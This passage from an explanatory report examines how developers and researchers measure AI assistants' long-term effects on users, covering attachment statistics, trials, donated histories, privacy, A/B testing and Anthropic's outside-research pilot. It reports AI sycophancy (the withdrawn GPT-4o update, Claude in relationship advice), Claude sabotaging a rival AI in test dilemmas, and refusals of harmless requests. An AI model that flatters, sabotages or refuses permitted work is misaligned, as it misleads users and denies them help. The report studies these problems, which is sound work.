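| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figures use slightly different definitions, since the message rate also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. For emotional attachment, the share of users is five times the share of messages. If the average user sent 25 messages a week, each affected user would send about five that showed attachment.

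Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 0.15% of them show signs of attachment in a given week, that is 1.2 million people. Weekly rates can't show whether these are the same people each time, which requires linking data from the same user across weeks. At one extreme, the same 0.15% of users could show signs of attachment every week for a year, which would suggest lasting dependence in a small group. At the other, different people could show them each week, which would suggest brief episodes among 7.8% of users, or about 62 million people, over the year.

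OpenAI warns that these estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, because the patterns are so rare. Counting people is also difficult because the classifier can make a mistake on any message. Someone who sends 25 messages gives it 25 chances to do so, which makes heavy users more likely to be counted wrongly.

### Randomized trials and repeated surveys

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out in its overview of long-term studies that logs of ordinary use are realistic but not designed to show cause and effect. A randomized trial can show cause and effect by assigning similar people to different experiences.

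Phang and colleagues describe a trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end but socialized less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Participants who spent more time using it tended to socialize less by the end, but the correlation was only −0.22, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation. Participants also chose how much extra time to spend, so those whose social lives were already getting worse may have used ChatGPT more.

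The voice groups had better results than the text group after the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment could bias the comparison, because the assigned version may have affected how long people talked.

Participants' answers about where they would seek emotional support are a more direct sign of cumulative influence. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6% among people assigned to personal conversations. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% among people who could choose their topics, and negligible among those assigned practical topics. Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, the difference between groups is good evidence that the personal conversations changed people's preferences.

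In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they wanted to talk to a person or an AI, and researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Even this short conversation with the AI shifted later preferences toward it, including among people who hadn't chosen it. The shift may be harmless, since someone may prefer AI support because it helped, but it is more worrying if they then stop turning to friends.

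Experiments with several sessions can also show which changes happen together. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) felt closer to a chatbot with each session and told it more about themselves. The study couldn't determine whether feeling closer led people to reveal more or revealing more made them feel closer. The paper suggests testing whether closeness in one session predicts what people reveal in the next.

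Longer studies lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. The study found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. But if 20% of the original group had become more isolated, and 25% of them replied compared with 40% of everyone else, only 13.5% of the replies would come from people who had become more isolated.

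The researchers used a statistical correction that estimates how likely each person was to reply. Its accuracy depends on its assumptions about why people dropped out. A developer's logs don't require survey replies, but they also contain no further data on people who stop using the product. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who replied had stopped using chatbots altogether, so a study based only on logs would have missed how they were doing.

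### Donated histories

Researchers outside the companies can now follow individuals by asking them to donate their chat histories. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 people who requested their records from OpenAI under European data protection law. The histories contained 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants had been active for an average of 714 days, far longer than almost all WildChat users.

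The most striking change was that the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Participants also discussed health and mental health more often, and more of them came to treat ChatGPT as a companion.

Users may have followed more suggestions because ChatGPT made more of them, not because they became easier to influence. Over the whole period, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored one in 24.6%, so they accepted about 43% of the time when ChatGPT offered one. A rise in this acceptance rate over time would be much better evidence of growing influence. An analyst would still have to compare each donor with their own past, because donors started using ChatGPT at different times.

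*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) used a similar approach with 52 people, who donated 140,834 messages from ChatGPT or Claude. It examined how often they asked an assistant to tell them what to do about personal questions, and how this changed between December 2022 and August 2026. A study of Tom's reliance would need something close to this, but 52 volunteers can't show how common a pattern is among hundreds of millions of users.

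Karnam and colleagues required donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded people who had tried ChatGPT and given up. People with the most sensitive histories may also be the least willing to share them. But the donors wrote their messages before they knew about the study, so the study couldn't have affected most of what they typed.

### The privacy cost of linking

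Linking a person's conversations makes them easier to identify, even with all names removed. Suppose each of Tom's conversations reveals a different fact about him that is true of one person in ten. If the facts are unrelated, five of them together fit one person in 100,000, and eight fit one in 100 million, which might be enough to identify him.

Consent lets people decide whether to take that risk but doesn't remove it. Karnam and colleagues paid participants $5 for their conversations, or about one cent per conversation. They informed participants of the risks, didn't collect the file containing names and contact details, and plan to delete the data within three years of finishing the project. They also acknowledge that the conversations themselves could reveal who someone is. Tom's history would also include messages from Ruth, who never agreed to take part.

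Some privacy protections conflict with one another. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collected students' ChatGPT histories and kept no link between each history and its donor. This made donors harder to identify, but it also prevented anyone from finding and deleting a history if its donor later changed their mind. *LLMs as Oracles* did not save the conversations. Its tool opened each history in the participant's own browser and processed the text only in memory, but it sent the text to Google's Gemini model for analysis, after telling participants that it would.

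A developer already has the conversations and doesn't need to copy them anywhere. Phang and colleagues stored only the classifiers' labels with an internal user number, which they linked only to the survey answers. No person read the conversations. But a record showing that one user sought comfort on 40 of the past 60 days is sensitive even if it includes no text.

Keeping labels instead of conversations would let a developer follow people for a year without storing their chats. But nobody could later apply a better classifier to the old conversations or check whether the original one had made mistakes.

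The published result can reveal much less than the linked records behind it. A system could reduce each person's year to one yes-or-no answer, as in the earlier example of differential privacy, then delete the individual records and publish only a noisy count. The count would be enough to detect a habit like Tom's spreading among users. It couldn't show whether Tom can still write to Ruth on his own, because the messages he writes without Claude never appear in the logs.

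## Finding the cause and changing the assistant

Suppose a developer finds that the share of its users who regularly ask for help with difficult family messages has risen from 2% to 3% in six months. The assistant may have made people more reliant on such help, but many other things could cause the same rise. The six months may have ended in December, when families argue about holidays. A popular video may have recommended using the assistant this way, or many new users may have joined who have more family trouble than the old ones. The developer may have released a phone app that makes it easier to paste in a message.

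Ratings can drift just as easily. If 80 of 100 users approve of an assistant and half of the other 20 stop using it, approval among the remaining users rises from 80% to 89%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Analysts can also draw the wrong conclusions from logs about which responses keep people coming back. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of people doing homework, who may use an assistant more than other people do and also receive more factual responses. Factual responses would then be correlated with heavy use in the logs even if they had no effect on it.

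A developer can rule out many such explanations because it decides who gets a new version and when.

### Comparing versions

The most reliable way to test whether a new version caused a change is a random holdback. The developer gives the new version to nearly everyone but keeps a randomly chosen group, perhaps 1% of users, on the old one. News and holidays affect both groups alike, so if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the new version is the likely cause.

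Distinguishing a rate of 2.2% of users from 2.0% takes about 81,000 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for detecting a rise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends limiting the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 137,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily run a test of that size.

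A holdback compares the new version with the old one, so it can't measure the effect of using an assistant at all. Held-back users may also open a rival's assistant, which makes the two groups more alike. If the new version keeps people who would otherwise have left, the remaining users in the two groups won't be comparable, so the developer has to count everyone it originally assigned, including those who left.

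Measuring cumulative influence would require keeping the old version unchanged for about a year. That is a long time for a company like OpenAI, which made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. A developer that thinks its new version is safer also has a good reason not to withhold it.

People's requests also depend on which version of the assistant they are using. Someone may request complete drafts only because the new version keeps offering them. To separate this from a lasting change in the person, the developer could give both groups the same version for a final week and compare their requests. The classifier would then process responses from the same version in both groups, which removes one source of unequal errors.

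The developer can also release the new version in some regions first. Suppose the share of people asking for help with family messages rises from 2.0% to 2.6% in regions that have the new version, and from 2.0% to 2.3% in regions still waiting for it. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of 0.3 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influences all regions equally, such as a worldwide news story. When the remaining regions get the new version, the gap should narrow, which gives the developer a second test.

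The estimate is wrong if the regions would have drifted apart anyway, for example because one of them held an election. Choosing the early regions at random helps, but there may be too few regions for a convincing result. With ten regions, there are 252 ways to pick five. Even if every early region rose more than every late one, a complete split in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of those 252 picks, or 0.8% of the time, which does not meet the 0.5% standard.

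The simplest design compares the days just before a version change with the days just after. It can identify an abrupt effect if nothing else changed at the same time. Qiu and colleagues used a more careful form of this design to find the downturns in diversity on WildChat. But new versions often arrive with new features, publicity and first-time users. Following only people who were active both before and after the change excludes newcomers, and repeating the comparison on dates without a release shows how often similar jumps occur without a new version.

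Slow effects are nearly impossible to detect this way. A habit that spreads by one percentage point over a year grows by about 0.04 points in two weeks, which is roughly the sampling error for a 2% rate among 100,000 conversations.

Assistants also create some random variation by themselves, since the same prompt can produce different responses. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* develops methods that use this variation to estimate how a feature of a response, such as empathy, affects users. Features interact, which makes this harder. For example, users might like an empathetic response but find it annoying when it also contains a lot of facts. The approach is also better suited to estimating the effect of one response than the effect of a year of responses.

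### When users read each other's text

Comparing individuals works only if one person's version of the assistant doesn't affect anyone else, which statisticians call the assumption of no interference. The assumption is reasonable for Tom's private messages to Ruth, but not for homogenization, because people pick up phrases from their colleagues.

Suppose 10% of reports in offices without an assistant contain a certain stock phrase. Using the assistant raises a person's chance of writing the phrase by 10 percentage points. Reading colleagues' reports raises it by as much as 20 more points, in proportion to the share of colleagues who have the assistant. Giving everyone the assistant would therefore raise the rate by 30 points, to 40%.

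| Who gets the assistant | Rate with it | Rate without it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the people in every office | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Everyone in half the offices | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Everyone in half the offices, but a fifth of what people read comes from other offices | 38% | 12% | 26 points |

Comparing individuals reveals only a third of the effect, because people without the assistant have picked up the phrase too. Interference can also make this comparison overstate the effect, as it would if people avoided a phrase because their colleagues overused it.

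The remedy is to randomize whole groups, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends when effects spread within teams or classes. This takes many more people, because members of a group resemble one another and each adds less information. The number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. With offices of 50 people and a correlation of 0.1, the experiment needs 5.9 times as many people.

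Social media platforms have the same problem, so they divide their users into groups that mostly interact with one another. According to *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026), platforms with hundreds of millions of users typically build millions of these groups. People deep inside a group give the cleanest comparison because all their contacts have the same version as they do. But on one very large platform, these people differed in engagement from those at the edges, so results for them may not apply to everyone.

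AI developers usually don't know who reads whose text. Workplaces are natural groups, but most published usage studies exclude business accounts. Regions and language communities are natural groups too, so when an effect spreads between people, releasing a version region by region has an advantage over holding it back from individual users.

Users can also affect one another through the assistant, as in Qiu and colleagues' feedback loop. In that case, randomizing by office or region wouldn't leave any group unaffected. To test the loop, a developer would have to train separate versions of the assistant on data from separate groups of users.

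### The GPT-4o update

Even a randomized experiment can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares them with the rest.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI said each had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together the changes, which included a new reward signal based on users' ratings, had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

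Offline tests, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test compared ratings, preferences between paired responses and patterns of use. The small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on interviews with staff, that these people were also more likely to come back every day.

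OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before release, in what it calls "vibe checks." Some of them thought the update's behavior was slightly off, but their testing didn't explicitly cover flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

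The earlier version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version came from one of those updates. Complaints had alerted the company to a sudden jump in flattery, but it had not withdrawn the March version, which brought a smaller increase.

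OpenAI gave two somewhat different explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, while a longer account published later that week attributed it to the combination of changes. Since each change had passed its own test, the best way to settle the question would be to train versions with different combinations of the changes and compare them.

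OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider blocking a release over personality problems, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

A larger A/B test might not have helped. The test mostly measured whether people liked the update, and they did, so a larger one would have measured the same thing more precisely. Approval is also a weak measure after release, because once ratings are part of training, a rise in approval may show only that the training worked. Sharma and colleagues also found higher approval for conversations with more potential to distort users' beliefs. How often people return is no better, since both usefulness and dependence bring people back. Low ratings are more informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

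Approval can also fail to reflect improvements. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, it found no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This suggests that they didn't make ordinary responses worse, but a developer that relied on preferences would have had no reason to add them.

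Usage remained one of OpenAI's goals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff in a message that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says that when people come back to ChatGPT, it shows that they find it useful.

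### From a finding to new training data

Developers can use findings about usage to change a model without adding any user's conversations to the training data. With Clio, for example, analysts can look for clusters of harmless requests that Claude often refuses. Tamkin and other members of the Clio team said in a 2024 interview that Anthropic hires people to write new examples on these topics and also generates synthetic ones. This protects users, but the writers know only the topic. If Claude refused because of the way people phrased their requests, the new examples might not fix the problem.

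Not every finding requires training. When Clio revealed that safety classifiers were wrongly flagging résumés, Anthropic could correct the classifiers and leave Claude unchanged.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with one million conversations and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6% involved requests for personal guidance. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic focused on relationships, which had the most sycophantic conversations overall.

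Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But more frequent pushback can't explain much of the sycophancy in relationship conversations. If pushback raises the risk of sycophancy by nine percentage points, then six more points of pushback would add only about half a point to the overall rate. Pushback may have a stronger effect in relationship conversations, or hearing only one side of a dispute may matter more.

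Anthropic used patterns in how users pushed back to write artificial relationship scenarios. In training, Claude gave two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution. To test the new models, Anthropic gave them the beginnings of real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas.

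Many things changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't determine how much the new data contributed. Training the same model with and without the data would show its effect. The test also used deliberately difficult conversations, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy fell in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a pattern like homogenization, but in the assistant's own responses. A single "goblin" in a metaphor is harmless, but use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Staff found the increase after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, but they weren't alarmed until it became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

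ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This didn't prove that training was responsible, because people who choose a Nerdy assistant may also bring up goblins more often. OpenAI therefore took responses to the same task from training and compared those that contained the creature words with those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style favored responses with goblins or gremlins, which differences among users can't explain.

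The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, possibly helped by training on text that earlier models had written. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding assistant.

In October 2025, OpenAI made a more consequential change by training the model to avoid responses that it had worked with mental health experts to define as undesired in sensitive conversations. It measured how common these responses were before and after the training, and estimated that they had become 65% to 80% less common, depending on the subject.

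In each case, the developer changed how the assistant responds and then checked its responses. None of the reports shows whether users became less reliant on the assistant or whether their writing became more varied. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

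### When a measure becomes a target

A monitored figure may stop being useful once a developer trains a model to improve it, because the figure can improve without the problem getting better (Goodhart's law). For example, an assistant trained against Sharma and colleagues' grader could learn to add "you know best" while still making every decision for the user. An assistant trained for variety could keep using the same river metaphor in different words.

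Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found evidence of this problem. They tested how often Claude misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by sabotaging a competing AI. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios reduced the rate from 22% to 15%, and training on responses that included more ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, so the test had become less useful for detecting the misbehavior that remained.

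OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as one of the reward signals in training GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In offline tests, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users.

The A/B tests are good evidence that the new model caused the drop. But if the graders used for training and measurement had the same blind spots, both could have missed some flattery. Outside evidence suggests that much of the improvement was real. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues. Some users also complained that GPT-5 was colder.

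The objection is weaker for slow changes in people. A yearly count of users who have become more reliant would arrive too late for a developer to use it to reward individual responses. The developer could still use it to choose between versions, but even that creates some distortion. If five versions are equally good and the developer picks the one with the best measured result, that result will overstate the version's quality by an average of about 1.2 times the typical measurement error. Measuring the chosen version again on new data corrects this.

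A common remedy is to keep some measures out of training and use them only as checks. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and wanted advice. This reduced misbehavior on the original test just as much with far less data, and the model did better in the audits too. Because these conversations were so different from the test, the test remained a more meaningful check.

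Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily train on something they meant to keep for evaluation. A measure can also gradually lose its independence from training if staff keep adjusting the training until the measure improves.

Human judges can provide another check. In OpenAI's automated test of conversations about emotional reliance, the October 2025 model met the company's standards 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5, a 94% drop in failures. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found only 42% fewer undesired responses. The baselines differed, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grader was too generous, but it is a good reason to publish both results. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, agreeing with one another only 71% to 77%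 of the time.

Developers can also replace a measure before training makes it unreliable. As with any change of classifier, they then need to run the old and new versions on the same conversations so they can compare results from before and after the change.

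## Who can run these analyses and check the results

A developer that monitors its own assistant chooses the questions, holds the conversation data and decides what to publish. For a long time, outsiders could do little more than read the published results. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, complained in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that AI companies let researchers test products for harmful uses but gave them no information about how people used those products.

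In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations, which it believes no AI company had done before. OpenAI's usage study, by Chatterji and colleagues, had co-authors from Duke and Harvard, but they wrote it with OpenAI employees.

### How the pilot worked

Anthropic chose Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford University's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It wanted expertise it lacked, and it already knew all three groups and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot.

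Work began in February 2026. Each group proposed research questions and turned them into facets, with technical help from Anthropic staff. The groups tried the facets on WildChat and could revise them one last time. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the facets on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May. Staff read every cluster before sending the results to the groups, which had about 60 days to analyze them and share a draft.

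The agreements let Anthropic review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic requested some corrections to descriptions of its method. The groups are free to publish findings inconvenient to Anthropic.

| Group | Subject | Product | Share of clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
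|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people and Claude work together | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Time saved by coding agents | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the facet that Anthropic withheld entirely because of its wording. Anthropic says it shared most clusters about misuse and redacted only those that described how users got around its safeguards. But the Stanford team (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* that Anthropic removed conversations for breaking its usage policies, and that these made up fewer than 5% of the total. Researchers need to know which account is right before they use these data to study misuse, because most of it would still be there under Anthropic's account but gone under Stanford's.

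Anthropic has published the exact results the groups received, which total 2,077 rows according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Other researchers can use them to check the groups' arithmetic, but not whether Claude labeled the conversations correctly.

### What the groups found

Shao and colleagues found that 56% of tasks were consequential or high-stakes, meaning they affected other people, were hard to undo or could do serious damage. Legal and financial questions ranked highest. Anthropic summarized this as over half of Claude conversations, but 34% of conversations contained no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Similarly, Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations the researchers could assess, or about 47% of all conversations.

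In 72% of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. About half contained some friction, such as a vague request that Claude misread, and users tried to fix the problem in 79% of these. Only 0.8% restarted, but the data can't show when someone gave up and opened a new chat.

There is little evidence that Claude labeled these conversations accurately. For each facet, the Stanford team labeled ten WildChat conversations by hand. Claude's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the prompts until the labels matched on all ten. Because the team fitted the prompts to those ten conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence that Claude labeled others accurately. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

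Oxford's and METR's papers were unfinished when Anthropic announced the results. In Oxford's early results, users' feelings were correlated with Claude's behavior. For example, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. However, Claude rated both sides of each conversation, so a generally pleasant chat may have received high ratings for both.

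METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. METR used Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and those estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. METR could check its work in more ways when it used raw transcripts. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the researcher looked through 100 messages to confirm that a person, not a model, had typed them, a kind of check that the pilot didn't allow.

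### How independent the pilot was

The groups chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, which outsiders can't do with a company's report. Some findings were unflattering. For example, Shao and colleagues attribute 38.6% of the friction to the model alone, mostly because its abilities were limited or it invented facts.

Anthropic controlled every step between the question and the result. It picked the partners, paid for the runs, drew the samples, supplied the model that read the conversations and reviewed the results. Partners that hope for a second study also have some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

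Anthropic gives sensible reasons for these limits. It kept the conversations on its own servers to protect users. Outside groups couldn't refine their questions over several weeks, as Anthropic's own researchers do, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic withheld the clusters about evading safeguards so that the techniques wouldn't spread. It let its Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, make the final decision about what to share, to keep the focus on good research.

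None of this shows whether the labels are right. If Claude mislabeled a tenth of the conversations, neither the groups nor anyone using the public data could tell. An outside group could test for this without seeing private chats by recruiting Claude users who agree to share their conversations, labeling those by hand, and having Anthropic run the same facets on them. Anthropic could also use secure hardware, like the kind Google uses for its Recorder app, to prove which program it ran, though not that the sample was fair.

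Other researchers want sources that don't depend on the companies. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (Guo, August 2026) reports researchers' complaint that companies release only the data they want others to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," said Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford. Reuel and Shayne Longpre, a recent graduate of the MIT Media Lab, lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets of conversations that people agreed to share. It covers 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025.

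The collection has enough data to check claims about common uses across several assistants, but not about rare problems. If severe reality distortion potential were as common in it as Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations, it would contain about 19 cases. It also contains little evidence about change over time, because it averages about five conversations per user.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a much larger collection, from a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults, or about 52 each, so researchers could follow many of the same people through the year. The panel covers only one assistant in one country, and people willing to share their chats may use ChatGPT differently from those who aren't.

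### What one developer's data leave out

The pilot covered only part of Claude's use because Anthropic excluded customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and those who use its API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own products. The data therefore wouldn't include someone who talks to Claude through another company's tutoring app. It also wouldn't show whether a firm's employees had all started writing reports in the same style with an Enterprise account. METR's sample included only Claude Code users who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

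Developers include different products in their analyses. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Google's ATLAS study draws on its API as well as the Gemini app and AI Mode in Search. A difference between Google's results and another developer's may therefore come from the products each included.

Each company's records also cover only its own products. Suppose Tom starts using ChatGPT for half of his messages to Ruth. Anthropic's records would show him relying on Claude half as much, although he still never writes to her without help. If he ran a model on his own computer, no developer would have any record of it. Researchers would have to learn about such use from surveys or from volunteers who share their files.

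The outside groups also received less data than Anthropic's own researchers use. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a system that samples conversations every day and links usage to survey answers. Each outside group had a sample from one fixed period, though METR also used a separate follow-up sample, according to Captain Compliance. Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy threat model if it supported research that follows people over time, so the pilot's privacy checks don't cover studies of cumulative influence, which need that kind of data.

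### Asking the same question everywhere

Effects that several assistants share can be detected only if developers measure them in the same way, and so far they mostly haven't. Shao and colleagues found that Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2% of conversations. Google found that attempts to automate a whole task made up less than 10% of AI conversations in non-routine cognitive work. Google's users may delegate less, but the gap may also reflect the studies' different definitions, kinds of work and models.

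Studies that start from the same categories can still be hard to compare. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all used O*NET, the US database of occupations. Anthropic sorted conversations into its own three-level grouping of O*NET tasks. Microsoft and OpenAI used a list of broader work activities, but OpenAI combined them into still broader groups before publishing.

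The broadest findings may hold despite these differences. David, a co-author of OpenAI's study, compared research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the podcast episode *I read the AI usage reports* and concluded that the three companies mostly agree. Their agreement about what people commonly do with assistants is reassuring, but a gradual change in users would probably be much smaller than the differences in results caused by the studies' methods.

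Researchers who have the conversation text still can't always run the comparison they want. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used ShareChat, a collection of publicly posted conversations with five assistants. It left Claude out of its main comparison because Claude's data format didn't match the others.

Because Shao and colleagues published the definitions of their 17 facets, OpenAI or Google could measure the same things in its own conversations. Different models may still label the same text differently, as Pinterest found with posts that broke its rules, so each developer could also run its classifier on the same public conversations and publish the labels. If one classifier flagged 6% of a WildChat sample and another flagged 3%, a similar gap between the companies' figures for their own conversations would probably come from the classifiers.

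Two developers could measure homogenization across all their users while sharing very little. Suppose they use the same embedding model on the same kind of text from equally large groups of users. The combined variance is the average variance within the groups plus a quarter of the squared distance between their centers (the average embedding for each group). If the variance is 9 within each group and the centers are 10 apart, the combined variance is 34. If the centers later move to 4 apart, it drops to 13, even though the variance within each group is still 9. Publishing the centers as well as the variances would reveal this change, and an average over 250,000 people contains very little information about any one of them.

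### Objections to monitoring conversations at all

Privacy protections don't settle whether a company should analyze people's conversations at all. Tom asked Claude for help with a message, not to take part in research, and Ruth didn't agree to anything.

Companies have set different consent rules for these analyses. Chatterji and colleagues excluded ChatGPT users who had opted out of training. Anthropic states in its appendix that everyone in the Claude Code sample had opted in to having their data used to improve models, but it mentions no such condition for the two Claude.ai samples. Someone who turns off training may reasonably assume that their data won't be used for research either.

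A company that already stores users' conversations can argue that analyzing them for group patterns adds little risk compared with storing them. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that Anthropic has trained on consumer conversations by default since September 2025 and keeps them for up to five years, or 30 days if users opt out. The argument depends on the company having a good reason to keep the text that long, and research gives it one more reason to do so.

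Asking everyone for consent first would respect users more, but it has drawbacks. Karnam and colleagues point out that people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. Those who agree may also be unrepresentative, and they may not understand what they agreed to. WildChat users had to accept an explicit agreement, yet *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) questions how many of them read or understood it. A company could compromise by offering a separate, clearly labeled way to opt out of research and publishing the share of users who did, so that readers could judge how much the sample might be missing.

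The surveillance objection is harder to answer because the same software can serve very different purposes. An operator can skip the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, as Anthropic already does in safety runs that staff can trace to accounts. Even the research pilot was linked to enforcement, since Anthropic passes group results about rule-breaking to its Safeguards team. Tamkin and colleagues also published Clio's prompts, so a government or employer could build a version without the protections.

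Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a system like Clio could be used for inappropriate monitoring. They respond by restricting access, collecting and keeping as little data as possible, and not punishing users automatically based on Clio's results. These rules address misuse inside Anthropic, but users have to trust the company to follow them, and the rules can't stop someone else from copying the method.

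Governments may also want the conversations themselves. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the policies of six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It explains that US law allows but doesn't require companies to disclose conversations in an emergency, so differences between the policies reflect the companies' own choices.

Group results can create risks even when nobody can identify a person in them. Stanford's data include clusters for 153 countries, linked to other facets. If a similar study showed that people in one country were increasingly asking how to organize protests, their government could block the assistant or watch likely organizers. A larger minimum cluster size wouldn't prevent this. Anthropic doesn't count patterns among large anonymous groups as a privacy harm, but says researchers should consider group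 privacy when they design and approve a study.

Tamkin and colleagues accept that users might find Clio invasive, and say they responded by being open about what it does and what they learn from it. They add that Clio can reduce interference with users by showing where safety classifiers flag harmless requests. Openness is fairer than secrecy, but it could lead people like Tom to stop pasting in family messages. The monitored conversations would then be less representative, and a drop in personal requests could be mistaken for a change in what people need.

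### Legal routes to the data

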